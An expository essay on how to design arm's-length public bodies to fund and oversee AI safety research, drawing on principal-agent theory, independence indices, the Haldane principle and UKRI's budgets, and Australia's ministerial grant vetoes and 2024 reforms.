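# Designing arm's-length public bodies to fund and oversee AI safety research

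## What arm's-length bodies are and why AI safety research raises the question

An arm's-length body is a public organisation that a government funds but that takes its operational decisions without ministers' approval. Britain uses such bodies to regulate energy markets, inspect workplaces, forecast the weather and hand out research grants. AI safety research is work on finding, measuring and reducing the dangers of advanced AI systems. Governments have begun to fund it, but ministers cannot easily judge it, and many of the people who can judge it work for the companies that build the systems. This complicates the old question of how far ministers should stand back from research they fund.

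### Between a ministry and a charity

Arm's-length bodies vary in how independent they are of ministers. The British government's guidance page *Public bodies* distinguishes three types. An executive agency, such as the Met Office, the weather service, has its own management but remains legally part of a ministry. A non-departmental public body, such as the Environment Agency, sits outside the ministry and works within a strategic framework that ministers set. A non-ministerial department, such as the energy regulator Ofgem, is a government department without its own minister and answers to Parliament through the ministers who sponsor it. According to the Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies Handbook*, the choice of type should depend on how much freedom from ministers the body needs to do its job. The ministry that funds a body and answers for it in Parliament is called its sponsor department.

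A minister can instruct the staff of an ordinary ministry unit, move its budget or close it. The trustees of a private charity can refuse a minister outright, but the charity has no claim on tax revenue, no legal power over companies and no duty to explain its choices to parliament. An arm's-length body has some of a charity's freedom, but it spends public money and sometimes holds public powers.

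Pagel, McKee and Flynn (2025), in *Strengthening the institutions*, suggest that a state might want an arm's-length body for functions that need specialist expertise and freedom from political pressure. In Britain, however, the Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's Length Bodies* lets a department set one up only as a last resort, and only with the consent of Cabinet Office ministers and the Treasury minister in charge of spending. Gill and Dalton (2023), in *When should public bodies exist?*, object that the last-resort rule pushes government into unsuitable arrangements, and argue that government should use a public body wherever that is the best option.

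Ministers are still creating arm's-length bodies. Anna Turley, a Cabinet Office minister, told parliament in February 2026 that the government had announced ten since July 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Arms Length Bodies*, 2026). By November, *The blob* (Evans, 2026) had counted 15 new bodies in two years. Turley also confirmed that a review of all arm's-length bodies was under way and had already led to closures. In that climate, a new AI safety body's survival would depend heavily on whether it had a statutory footing, meaning that an act of parliament sets out its existence and powers, so ministers alone cannot undo them.

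### Four kinds of independence, and what balances them

"Independent" is too vague a term to guide the design of a public body, because a minister can put pressure on a body in at least four ways. A body protected from one kind of pressure may still be exposed to another.

The bluntest form of control is the power to appoint the head and the board, set the length of their terms, and dismiss them. Removal protection, a rule that office-holders can lose their posts only for stated causes such as misconduct, limits the power to dismiss. But it doesn't cover reappointment, so a chair who hopes for another term has a reason to be agreeable well before the current one ends.

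Funding gives ministers a less visible form of control. A minister who dislikes a body's work can cut its grant the next year without mentioning the work. Some bodies avoid this by charging fees. The Competition and Markets Authority, for example, ran at no net cost to the taxpayer in the year to March 2020, according to the Institute for Government's *Public bodies*. A body funded from its sponsor department's budget has to compete for that money, and the Treasury expects a robust business case for any large allocation.

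Ministers may also have powers over individual decisions. A power of direction lets a minister give the body legally binding instructions, and a ministerial veto lets a minister refuse a grant that the body has recommended. Under the Haldane principle in British research funding, however, experts should judge individual proposals and ministers should set only the broad direction.

The last kind concerns publication. A body may be free to investigate whatever it likes but still need its sponsor department's clearance to publish. This hardly matters for a museum, but it may matter more than the other three kinds for an organisation that produces only findings.

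Without accountability, this freedom would leave public money with people whom nobody elected and nobody can question. Accountability differs from control mainly in timing, because the body explains its decisions afterwards instead of getting a minister's approval beforehand. Auditors check its accounts, members of parliament question its head, outside reviewers examine it from time to time, and it publishes reasons for its decisions. Under the guidance in *Public bodies*, a British review has an independent leader and covers accountability, governance, efficacy and efficiency.

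The Institute for Government, a think tank, argued during the current review that closing a public body does not necessarily improve accountability, though politicians sometimes treat abolition as the surest way to do so. It said accountability comes from getting legislation, reporting lines, performance measures and budgets right. Governments neglect this dull work. *Central oversight of arm's-length bodies* (2021), by Britain's National Audit Office, described the extent and nature of these bodies as "still poorly understood".

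### The delegation problem

Political scientists use principal-agent theory, which economists developed to analyse contracts, to explain why research funding needs an intermediary. In this theory, the principal needs a task done but cannot do it, and the agent does it for them. Guston (2000), in *Between Politics and Science*, applies the theory to governments and scientists. He starts from the geologist John Wesley Powell, who told a commission of the US Congress in 1884 that law could not directly control scientific work because the people doing it had to keep changing it as they went. Guston concludes that the basic fact of science policy is that scientists know things about the conduct of research that politicians do not.

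Two difficulties follow, both named after problems in insurance. Adverse selection arises before the funder awards any money. The people most eager to buy health insurance are often those most likely to fall ill, and the insurer cannot easily tell who they are. A minister choosing between research teams has the same problem, since the most confident proposal may not necessarily come from the most able team. Moral hazard arises after the award. Fire insurance gives an owner a reason to burn the building down, and a grant gives a researcher the means to do something other than what the funder wanted. Guston's example is "bootstrapping", in which scientists hold back part of one project's money for another, usually more exploratory one. The diverted money may well produce better science, but the minister has no way of knowing.

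A funding body staffed by people who understand the field eases both difficulties but creates another. Braun (1993), in *Who Governs Intermediary Agencies?*, compared agencies in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and found that they slid into "almost symbiotic" relationships with the people they funded. Agencies usually choose proposals by peer review, in which other specialists in the field judge them, so an agency depends on scientists both to choose the research and to carry it out. Braun calls the outcome a double-edged sword. Scientists accept a political programme more readily when it comes through an agency they trust, but the programme becomes subject to bargaining inside the agency. When the bargaining steers a public body towards the interests of those it funds or oversees, the result is usually called capture.

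Pressure also comes from ministers. Braun and Guston (2003), in their review *Principal–agent theory and research policy*, write that research councils seemed to belong to scientists in the decades after the Second World War, and increasingly to politicians by the time of writing. They expect neither state to last. They argue that councils do best when they balance the two sides, which requires independence from both.

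They also report a simple game-theoretic model by Barend van der Meulen that shows why the relationship between the government and scientists is unstable. The government can trust or monitor, and the scientists can comply or not. If the government trusts, the scientists gain by following their own interests. The government then gains by monitoring, which makes the scientists comply. Once they comply, monitoring wastes money, so the government goes back to trusting. One side always has a reason to change its choice. Van der Meulen's solutions all rely on the two sides dealing with each other for years: a funding agency that stands between them, peer review that both value, agreement on goals, and competition among the scientists.

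Principals can also cheat, a possibility that Braun and Guston think the literature often overlooks. A minister may announce a ten-year programme and cancel it in the third year. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and their standard example is a government that announces it will build no flood defences on a flood plain, so that nobody will build houses there. People build anyway because they expect the government to relent once the houses are up, and it does. The government can make its promise believable by handing the decision to someone it cannot easily overrule. Young researchers deciding whether to commit their careers to a new field are in a similar position to investors deciding whether to build a power station, and an arm's-length funder serves partly to assure them that the money will still be there.

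### Independence on paper and in practice

Political scientists have tried to measure how independent public bodies are, mostly regulators. The best-known measure is Fabrizio Gilardi's, which *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (Gilardi, 2002) adapted from earlier measures of central bank independence. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) applied a fuller version to 106 regulators in 17 countries. That version runs from 0 to 1 and averages five dimensions: the status of the agency's head, the status of its board, its relationship with government and parliament, its financial and organisational autonomy, and the extent of its powers. Each item has a fixed score that a researcher can determine from the statute.

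A single minister might appoint a body's head (0) for a five-year term (0.60) that can be renewed once (0.50). The head may hold no other government office (1.00), the minister can dismiss the head only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.67), and the law does not require the head to be independent (0). If the six items count equally, the head's status scores 0.46. If the minister could dismiss the head at will, that score would fall to 0.35. The head's status is only a fifth of the total, so the whole index would fall by about 0.02, even though the dismissal rule might be decisive in a crisis.

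Other features of the scoring fit a research body badly. An agency gets full marks for having no formal obligations to parliament, so accountability lowers its independence score. It also gets full marks for drawing its whole budget from fees on the industry it regulates, because Gilardi was measuring distance from politicians. A safety body funded entirely by fees from AI companies would therefore score well, though it might be the easiest of all to capture. The scoring also omits the freedom to publish findings.

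The index still shows how much independence governments choose to give regulators. No regulator scored above 0.83, the mean was 0.41, and about a fifth of the cases scored zero because a ministry did the regulating itself. Regulators of telecommunications and electricity scored about twice as high as those for medicines, food safety and the environment. Gilardi explains this difference with the flood-plain argument. Utilities need private investors, and those investors need governments to keep their promises. Bodies that protect the public from harm do not depend on such investors, which suggests that an AI safety body will not get strong protections for its independence by default.

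In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. They compare an index of formal independence with a measure of actual independence, based on signs such as how often people move between the agency and politics or industry, and how much outsiders influence its budget. Across 16 regulators, formal independence explained about 5% of the variation in actual independence. Sweden's financial regulator had strong formal protections but little actual independence from politicians, while Sweden's competition authority was more independent than its statute would suggest.

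The conclusion from those 16 cases is probably too bleak, because the margin of error was larger than the effect itself and the data fit a strong link between formal independence and independence in practice about as well as no link. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) used a simpler test on 87 regulators, based on how long chief executives lasted and how often a new government was followed within six months by a new chief executive. Formal independence did predict independence in practice, but the effect was modest, and the strength of the rule of law in the country mattered far more. Hanretty and Koop estimate that to make the Greek financial regulator as free as the German one, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the regulator nearly the strongest statute in the sample. Their test can mistake obedience for independence, since a chief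 executive who always does as the minister wishes will also last a long time. Formal protections are still worth having, because a legislature can rewrite a statute in a year but cannot change a country's respect for law that quickly. Designers should not expect these protections to secure independence on their own.

### Why AI safety research is a hard case

Safety research is more likely than most publicly funded research to embarrass important people, because it often usefully shows that something does not work, such as when a safeguard fails or a model has an ability its developer had not noticed. Such a result can hurt both the company and the minister, who may be seeking the company's investment. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised that safety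 work would "pave the way for increased adoption" of advanced AI. A department that wants adoption has an interest in what safety researchers report and when. Publication is therefore one of the first things to protect, though Gilardi's index leaves it out.

Expertise is scarce, and much of it sits inside frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. This makes peer review harder. Reviewers with a conflict of interest normally recuse themselves, meaning they stand aside from decisions in which they have a stake. Recusal works when there are plenty of other reviewers. But if six members of a ten-person panel have worked for, have taken money from or hope to join the companies in question, it leaves four people, who may not be the four who best understand the proposal.

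The companies also control the materials. A researcher who wants to study the inner workings of a closed model needs its weights, the numbers that training produces, and only the developer can provide them. Experiments on large models require a lot of specialised computing hardware, which few universities can afford. In 2023 the department wrote that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies and that no outsider could verify the results. A public body can therefore award a grant for work that the grantee cannot start. Companies are now a fourth party alongside the minister, agency and scientists in Braun's triangle, because they employ the experts, supply the materials and stand to lose from the findings.

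How much this matters depends on what the body is for, and people who call for "an AI safety body" often treat three separate jobs as one.

Funding research is closest to what research councils already do. The body chooses among proposals, so the main dangers are that a minister interferes with individual grants and that the research community favours its own members. Secure budgets over several years matter a lot because the work is slow.

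Testing or regulating companies is different work from funding research. A tester examines models and reports what it finds, while a regulator can also make rules, monitor compliance and impose penalties. The department said explicitly that its new institute would not be a regulator and would not be responsible for decisions to release models. A tester without legal powers depends on companies' consent, and a company that dislikes a critical report can be slower to provide its next model. A regulator can insist on access, but that power makes it a bigger target for lobbying by the industry and by ministers who worry about driving the industry abroad.

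Allocating computing power has had much less attention. A compute steward decides who may use publicly owned or publicly funded computing power for AI, and on what terms. It may publish no research, so freedom to publish matters less. It needs clear criteria and published reasons for its decisions, because time given to one team is unavailable to others, and a safety project may have to compete with a start-up that a minister wants to succeed.

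One body could do all three, which would make some sense because the same scarce experts could serve each job. But it might then be asking a company for early access to a model while funding a study of that company's failures and rejecting its application for computing time.

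## The British research councils and the Haldane principle

Seven research councils, each covering a group of subjects such as medicine or engineering, award most of the competitive grants that British scientists apply for. Since 2018 they have been part of an arm's-length body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). UKRI also includes Research England, which gives English universities block grants for research, and Innovate UK, which supports companies. Ministers set UKRI's budget, and under the Haldane principle they should leave the choice of individual projects to experts. Politicians of all the main parties say they support the principle, but they have disagreed about its meaning since it was named.

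### What Haldane recommended

R. B. Haldane, a lawyer and Liberal politician, chaired a committee on the machinery of government. Its 1918 report was mostly about how to divide work among ministries. Haldane thought each ministry should be responsible for a function, such as education or health, rather than a group of people, such as children or the old.

Haldane wanted ministries to keep running the research they needed for their own purposes. For research of wider use, he favoured the model of the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research, which dated from 1915. It had an advisory council of outside experts and answered to the Lord President, a senior minister with no large ministry to run. He recommended a similar arrangement for medical research, and other research councils later followed it. He did not lay down a general rule that scientists should decide how government spends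 its research money.

The historian David Edgerton, in *The 'Haldane Principle' and other invented traditions in science policy*, traces the phrase to a dispute between the parties in 1964. The Conservatives, then in government, accused Labour of wanting to control scientists. In February Austen Albu, a Labour MP and engineer, mocked them for discovering "a new scientific principle", by which independent establishments must do all the research that supports government policy. After Labour won that year's election and created a Ministry of Technology, Lord Hailsham, who had been the Conservative minister in charge of the research councils, called this a retrograde step. He said that since 1915 everyone had accepted what he called the Haldane principle, that government should run industrial research "through an independent council of industrialists, scientists and other eminent persons". Albu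 was referring to independent laboratories and Hailsham to independent councils, but neither was discussing who should judge individual grant proposals, which is all that the principle covers in law today.

Edgerton's main evidence is that the phrase "Haldane principle" is missing from earlier records. Sir Harry Melville's full 1962 account of the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research, which he ran, mentions no such principle. Edgerton searched *Nature*, parliamentary debates and an archive of academic journals and found two unrelated Haldane principles, the one about ministries and a scientific one from Haldane's nephew, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. He adds that the councils were never the main channel for government research. Radar and the atomic bomb both came from outside them. Times Higher Education reported that he told a British Academy debate in 2011 that the principle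 was an unhelpful myth. In LSE's *Lessons from the past* (2019), he praised Haldane's actual reasoning, which gave councils and ministries different kinds of research under different kinds of control.

Edgerton accepts, however, that the practice is older than the name. Between the wars, central government helped to pay for schools and universities without running them, and the research councils owed something to that habit. He also says that whether the principle is good is a separate question from whether it is Haldane's. His history is useful to anyone designing a new body mainly because it shows when people invoke the principle. They did so in 1964, 1972, the 1980s and 2009, each time because somebody was challenging the arrangement, and they changed its meaning to suit the quarrel. In 2009 the minister John Denham called the councils "guardians of the independence of science". Edgerton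 replied that on this view the government would decide who the guardians were and appoint them. Ministers still appoint UKRI's chair and chief executive.

### Ministries as customers

Lord Rothschild challenged the Haldane principle in the early 1970s. He was a biologist who had run research at Shell and then headed the Central Policy Review Staff, a think tank in the Cabinet Office that served the whole cabinet. In a 1971 report he argued that applied research needs a customer, who says what he wants and pays for it, and a contractor, who does the work if he can, and that ministries should be the customers. The government largely agreed, and in 1972 it decided to move part of the budgets of the agricultural, medical and environmental research councils to ministries, which would commission research from the councils.

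The advantage of this arrangement is that a ministry paying for work to solve its own problem will notice if the work is useless, whereas a council that depends on scientists for both advice and results may not. But a customer has to know enough to commission sensible work, and as Guston argued about delegation, politicians usually know less about research than the people doing it. The health ministry handed its share back to the Medical Research Council in 1981.

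Some AI safety work would suit a customer-contractor arrangement, in which a ministry specifies the research it wants and pays a laboratory to do it. For example, a ministry could commission a test of whether a particular model helps a novice make a pathogen. But it cannot specify research into a failure that nobody has yet imagined. A ministry can also decline to commission research whose results would be awkward, and one that is promoting AI adoption may often have reason to do so.

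### Willetts's three levels

In a statement to parliament in December 2010, David Willetts, the science minister in the coalition government, tried to settle which funding decisions ministers should make. Ministers would set the total research budget, divide it among the research councils, the national academies and the universities, and identify national priorities. Each council would set priorities within its own allocation without ministers' involvement. Researchers would judge individual proposals through peer review, and ministers would have no say over which projects or people received money.

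A dispute over the middle level arose within months. The Arts and Humanities Research Council had mentioned the "Big Society", the prime minister David Cameron's slogan for voluntary and community action, in its plans for a research programme on communities. Critics accused ministers of leaning on the council, which denied it. The complaint was about the programme's subject, so it did not depend on showing that a minister had picked a grant. Pressure from ministers would have broken Willetts's rule about the middle level. If there was none, the council had chosen to please the people who set its budget, which no rule could have prevented.

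Large buildings and new institutes did not fit the scheme neatly either. By the end of the coalition, the government was saying that, under the Haldane principle, ministers had a "legitimate role" in choosing large, long-lived investments. The blog Soft Machines, which quotes the government's statement, points out that a new institute needs a source of money for its running costs as well as a building. A minister who chooses an institute therefore also commits money that the councils would otherwise have allocated.

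### What section 103 binds

Parliament wrote the principle into the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*, which created UKRI. Under section 101, the minister may give UKRI grants of any size, on whatever conditions the minister considers appropriate, and may reserve money for a particular council. The minister must publish the amounts. Under section 102, the minister may also direct how UKRI allocates or spends those grants, and UKRI must comply.

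Under section 103 of the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*, in force since March 2018, the minister "must have regard to" the Haldane principle when making a grant to UKRI, setting the grant's conditions or giving UKRI a direction. The Act defines this as the principle that decisions on individual proposals are best made "following an evaluation of the quality and likely impact of the proposals", such as peer review. The minister must also have regard to UKRI's advice and to a reasonable balance between the councils' grants and Research England's block grants.

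A duty to have regard to something is a duty to consider it. A court might well quash a minister's direction if the minister had never considered the principle, but it would be much less likely to do so if the minister had considered it and departed from it for a rational reason.

The definition also does not specify who makes the decision. Willetts wanted researchers to decide, but section 103 requires only that a decision follow an evaluation. A minister could read the reviewers' scores, reject a grant, and claim to have respected the wording. Australian ministers have vetoed grants at that stage. A British minister would probably need to give UKRI a direction, which would make the intervention more visible, but the Act does not ban it outright.

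Parliament could have written a firmer rule for the research councils, as it did for Research England in the same Act. The minister "may not" frame Research England's conditions or directions by reference to particular research programmes or courses, or to the criteria for appointing academic staff and admitting students. Any condition must apply to every university, or to every university of a given description. The research councils have no such protection, so a minister can lawfully tie a council's money to a particular programme. The Haldane duty covers the research councils but not Research England.

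### How a theme can choose the winners

People can mean different things by the Haldane principle. On a strong reading, ministers set the total budget and perhaps some broad aims, and experts decide the rest, including how much each field receives. On a weak reading, experts only rank proposals against each other, and ministers may choose the fields, the programmes, the institutes and the towns that host them. Section 103 is closer to the weak reading because it mentions only individual proposals.

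An invented case shows how the two readings differ. Suppose a council has £20 million for AI safety research and holds an open competition. Sixty teams apply, reviewers rank the proposals and the council funds the best 12. Now suppose the minister makes the same money conditional on a programme of "assurance tools for AI in financial services", open only to teams with a bank as a partner and with results due in 18 months. Perhaps five teams qualify, and the council funds four of them. Reviewers still score every proposal and the minister never sees the list, so the process satisfies section 103, but someone who knew the field could have predicted the likely winners before the competition opened. A team that wants to study whether assurance tools miss deliberate deception by a model is unlikely to get in, because no bank has much reason to sponsor it.

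Ministers have a good case for choosing some themes. Voters elect them to decide, for instance, whether dementia or particle physics needs the money more, and reviewers who know only one of those fields cannot settle the question. AI safety is itself a theme, and a body devoted to it exists because somebody made a political choice. The problem arises when a theme is too narrow. A rough test is how many competent teams could plausibly win funding. If only three could, rather than forty, the minister has more or less chosen the grantees.

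### Research England's advisory group

In 2023 a minister put pressure on UKRI in a way that section 103 does not cover. Research England had recruited an advisory group on equality, diversity and inclusion. On 28 October, three weeks after Hamas attacked Israel, the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, posted a letter to UKRI's chief executive, Ottoline Leyser, on X. She expressed "disgust and outrage" at the appointment of people who, she said, had shared extremist views, named two academics and urged UKRI to close the group. One of them, Kate Sang of Heriot-Watt University, had posted "This is disturbing" with a link to a newspaper article about the home secretary's call for police to crack down on support for Hamas in Britain.

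UKRI suspended the group within days and opened an investigation, and some academics resigned from unpaid UKRI roles in protest. In March 2024 the investigators reported finding no evidence of support for a banned organisation or of any breach of the group's terms of appointment, and UKRI said it would reinstate the group. Donelan withdrew her allegation against Sang. Her department paid Sang £15,000 in damages without admitting liability, and the total cost to taxpayers, including legal costs, was more than £34,000. Donelan kept her post until the government lost the election that July.

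Donelan had not attached a condition to a grant or given a direction. The group advised on equality policy and did not judge proposals. It belonged to Research England, to which the Haldane duty does not apply. UKRI had no legal obligation to act on the letter, but probably did so partly because it came from the minister who set its budget and appointed its leaders.

In UKRI's defence, many employers would have suspended the group while investigating a public allegation that its advisers supported terrorism. The investigation was fair, and UKRI did not close the group, although Donelan had urged it to. Even so, the advisers lost four months of work, and other academics learned that a social media post could draw a public attack from the science secretary. Donelan eventually backed down because of libel law, which helped only because she had named individuals. A vaguer letter about the group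 as a whole might have had the same effect on UKRI without exposing her to a libel claim.

Ministers seem to have learned from the intervention, which Salmon (2026) calls "disastrous" in *The future relationship between politics and research in the UK*. Salmon is heartened that successive secretaries of state have since declined calls to overrule funders, even when being seen to act would have helped their reputations.

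### Ministers and UKRI's budget in 2026

Ministers have had far more influence through the structure of the budget. In October 2025 DSIT, then the science department, divided its spending plans into three priorities: curiosity-driven research, government and societal priorities, and support for innovative companies. UKRI then arranged its £38.6 billion for the four years from April 2026 into three matching "buckets" and added a fourth for skills, institutes and facilities that serve all three. The figures below come from UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*.

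| Bucket | 2026–27 (£m) | 2029–30 (£m) | Change | Four-year total (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven research | 3,653 | 3,638 | −0.4% | 14,484 |
| Government and societal priorities | 1,924 | 2,176 | +13.1% | 8,320 |
| Innovative companies | 1,638 | 1,945 | +18.7% | 7,366 |
| Shared skills, institutes and facilities | 2,004 | 2,227 | +11.1% | 8,416 |
| All UKRI | 9,220 | 9,986 | +8.3% | 38,586 |

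The curiosity-driven bucket is the largest, but it is the only one that shrinks in cash terms, and inflation will reduce its value further. Some of the fall comes from UKRI moving certain university funds into other buckets from 2027. Times Higher Education's *UKRI’s annual budget to hit nearly £10 billion by end of decade* reported concern that "blue sky" research faced a real-terms cut while the government became more prescriptive. The label "curiosity-driven" also overstates what the bucket contains, since about 61% of it is Research England's block funding for universities. The Campaign for Science and Engineering, a lobby group, describes this funding in *‘High-level mapping’ and past comparisons* as at best "non-Government directed". Grants for projects that researchers propose themselves come to £3.3 billion, less than 9% of UKRI's total.

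That £3.3 billion is also the only substantial part of the budget that UKRI breaks down by research council. Willetts's middle level depended on each council having its own allocation, within which ministers would not interfere. UKRI no longer publishes such allocations for most of its money. Cross-council programmes, each under a single senior official, now cover the priorities of ministers' industrial strategy. The councils still help to govern these programmes and make many of the investment decisions, so experts remain involved, but ministers now set more of the limits within which they work.

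AI is a good example of the change. Its funding in the government priorities bucket grows from £143 million in 2026–27 to £397 million in 2029–30, faster than any other sector there. Including support for AI companies, the four-year total is about £1.6 billion. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which usually funds computer science, has £1.2 billion over the same period for researchers' own proposals across all its subjects. Safety researchers whose ideas suit an AI programme can therefore apply for a growing pot of money, while the rest must compete with chemists and civil engineers for one that barely grows.

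Ministers say they leave choices within the buckets to UKRI, and a crisis in astronomy tested this in 2026. The Science and Technology Facilities Council, which pays for telescopes, particle physics and large laboratories, had a flat budget of about £840 million a year, and its costs were rising beyond that. In March, Patrick Vallance (2026), then the science minister, and Ian Chapman, UKRI's chief executive, wrote jointly to a Commons committee that nobody was discussing extra money with the Treasury, and that setting budgets for programmes was "the expert function of UKRI and its research councils". Their position is close to the strong reading of the Haldane principle, though it also left UKRI to take the blame for the cuts.

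In July UKRI announced that it would stop funding e-MERLIN, a network of seven radio telescopes run from Jodrell Bank in north-west England, after March 2028. It attributed the decision to "a rigorous prioritization process" (Lawless, 2026, *The future of the UK's renowned Lovell radio telescope is in question*). After an outcry, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Commons at the start of September, "There must be a way to save Jodrell Bank", and promised to find it. In *A Reprieve for Jodrell Bank?*, the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) argued that if UKRI found the £2.8 million for e-MERLIN without increasing the facilities council's budget, the council would have to cut something else, perhaps equally good science with fewer famous supporters. He recalled that political intervention had also saved e-MERLIN in an earlier funding crisis, in 2009.

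Burnham's promise did not immediately change UKRI's decision. Nine days later, a government spokeswoman told the Lords that the funding would still end in 2028 and defended the "evidence-based prioritisation process" behind the decision, according to the parliamentary record in Hansard's *Jodrell Bank Observatory* (2026). In October the University of Manchester, which runs the observatory, was looking for other funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Manchester seeks alternative Jodrell funds despite Burnham pledge* (2026).

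In October Burnham pledged £1 billion through UKRI for "world-leading clusters", places where both research and business are strong. The new science minister, Chris McDonald, told MPs that the money would come from a "reprioritisation of activity within UKRI", though not from curiosity-driven research, and that officials were still working out the details (Salmon, 2026, *Where will the £1bn for world-leading clusters come from?*). Seven months earlier Vallance had described setting programme budgets as UKRI's job, but here the prime minister chose the programme and its size, and UKRI had to find the money from commitments it had already made. Section 103 was probably no obstacle, because nobody in government had intervened in a decision on an individual proposal.

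By then UKRI had a new sponsor department. The government closed DSIT in 2026 and moved its research role to an enlarged business ministry. With DSIT gone, the official remit of the committee of MPs that had pressed Vallance over the telescopes shrank to the Government Office for Science, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). That committee has gone on questioning ministers about UKRI, but another committee now leads on scrutinising the new ministry and its public bodies. It also covers business and trade, so research funding will have to compete for its time.

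Salmon thinks the relationship between ministers and researchers is healthy on the whole but vulnerable because it rests on goodwill. In September the Conservatives, who are in opposition, promised "far clearer" guidance for UKRI, with tighter rules on which projects it could fund. Times Higher Education's *Haldane won’t stop us defunding ‘bizarre’ research, Tories say* (2026) reported that they did not regard the Haldane principle as an obstacle. The wording of the 2017 Act largely supports them. A minister who had duly considered the principle could write such rules into the conditions of the councils' grants without new legislation.

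## The Australian Research Council's vetoed grants

Until July 2024, an Australian minister could stop a single grant by striking the project off a list, without issuing a British-style direction. The Australian Research Council is the country's main public funder of non-medical basic research in universities, and it had about A$895 million to invest in 2023–24. Parliament made it an independent statutory agency in 2001, but the same law required the education minister to approve each project before it could receive money.

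### How a project reached the minister

*Australian Research Council Amendment (Review Response) Bill 2023*, a briefing for members of parliament by Prior and Brennan, describes the old procedure. The council's chief executive wrote the rules for each competition and the minister approved them. Universities then applied on behalf of their researchers. Usually at least two specialists wrote reports on each proposal, and the applicants could reply. At least two general assessors from the College of Experts, a standing panel of 318 researchers, then considered the reports and the reply. The proposals were ranked on the basis of these assessments, and a selection committee discussed the ranking before recommending projects and budgets to the chief executive. The chief executive also considered a statement from each applicant on how the work served the national interest, and sent the minister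 a list of projects to fund.

In the rounds starting in 2023 and 2024, 17.7% of applications succeeded. So by the time a project reached the minister, several people who knew the field had preferred it to at least four others and considered whether it was worth the money.

Until 2006 the council also had a board. When parliament abolished it, the academics' union said the board had been "a buffer" against political whims.

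### Thirty-two refusals

Four Liberal Party ministers refused 32 recommended grants over almost two decades, according to Times Higher Education. Most of the projects were in the humanities. The table uses the counts in the footnotes of *Trusting Australia's Ability* (Sheil, Dodds and Hutchinson, 2023), an independent review of the council. For every minister, the review cites the transcript of a Senate estimates hearing, where senators question officials about spending.

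| Minister | Year of refusal | Grants refused | Reported reason | Senate hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brendan Nelson | 2004 | 3 | Poor value for money | February 2006 |
| Brendan Nelson | 2005 | 7 | Poor value for money | February 2006 |
| Simon Birmingham | 2017 | 6 | Poor value for money | October 2018 |
| Simon Birmingham | 2018 | 2 | Poor value for money | October 2018 |
| Dan Tehan | 2020 | 5 | National security | June 2021 |
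| Stuart Robert (acting) | 2021 | 6 | Value for money, national interest | February 2022 |

These add up to 29, so the footnotes leave three of the 32 unexplained.

Ministers did not publicise their refusals. Robert's became public on Christmas Eve 2021, when the council announced A$258.6 million for 587 new projects. The announcement left out the six he had turned down, as InnovationAus reported in *Minister rejects six peer-reviewed ARC research grants on ‘national interest’ grounds*. In 2020, after security agencies reviewed 18 recommended proposals, Tehan approved 13 and refused five. Sheil and colleagues found that the process and grounds for the security refusals were not always clear, which led people to suspect political interference in those cases too.

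Robert refused about 1% of the projects recommended to him in that round, so the direct loss to research was small, but the damage to the council's relations with researchers was probably larger. Peer review depends on largely unpaid reviewers, and two members of the College of Experts resigned over the decision. One of them, Andrew Francis, said it was hard to ask colleagues for so much time and expertise when somebody outside the field could then make a "snap judgement". The presidents of Australia's five learned academies warned that perceived interference was eroding trust, and foreign governments and funding agencies objected.

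Slow approvals did a different kind of harm from the vetoes. The Senate Education and Employment Legislation Committee's *Issues raised* summarises submissions to a Senate inquiry, which complained that universities lost talented staff while they waited for results and that researchers near the end of a contract could be left without a job. This evidence is testimony rather than measurement. Slow decisions affected every applicant, so universities may well have lost more people to them than to the vetoes.

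The Research Committee of Australia's medical research council considers grants before the health minister hears about them, and Sheil and colleagues knew of no health minister who had refused one. Custom may explain the difference from the ARC, or history projects may just be easier to ridicule than cancer trials.

### The Sheil review

Jason Clare, the education minister in the Labor government elected in 2022, commissioned the review that August and chose Margaret Sheil, a former chief executive of the council, to lead it. Her panel received 223 submissions, and the government published the report in April 2023.

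Sheil and colleagues described expert review without political interference as the "global gold standard", and said British law enshrined it. That overstates section 103, which only requires ministers to consider the Haldane principle. The panel proposed that the minister approve the total budget and the rules for competitions, and that a new board approve individual grants. The minister could still stop a grant on national security grounds, but would have to notify parliament and give reasons. If the reasons were secret, they would go to parliament's intelligence committee. The government accepted all ten recommendations, some only in principle.

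### What the 2024 Act changed

Under the *Australian Research Council Amendment (Review Response) Act 2024*, in force since 1 July 2024, the minister appoints the board. It has a chair, a deputy chair and between five and seven other members, most of whom must have substantial experience of research or of managing it. Board members serve for up to five years, and the minister can reappoint them but can dismiss them only for listed causes such as misbehaviour, incapacity, bankruptcy or missing three meetings in a row. The first deputy chair, Susan Dodds, had sat on Sheil's panel.

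The board now chooses the chief executive, whom the minister used to appoint. It must first give the minister details of at least two candidates and a chance to comment on them.

Most grants now need only the board's approval. The board can approve a project only if it meets the published rules and has been through the assessment process they set out. The board drafts those rules, the minister approves them, and parliament can strike them down. The minister may also give the board binding directions, but "must not give a direction" about whether to approve a particular grant, which is a much firmer limit than section 103.

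The minister still has the final say on grants in three "designated" programmes: Centres of Excellence, and two schemes for training centres and research hubs that work with industry. A Centre of Excellence can receive A$1 million to A$5 million a year for up to seven years, and Australia's learned academies thought a ministerial decision was reasonable for investments of that size. But the minister can add other programmes to the list if they are nationally significant and will help build research capability. A national programme on AI safety could easily meet that test, and if it were added, the minister would decide each of its grants.

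The second remaining power covers the council's other grants. If the minister considers that a grant should not go ahead for reasons of security, defence or international relations, the minister must notify the board, which must comply. The minister can also end an existing grant on these grounds and demand the money back.

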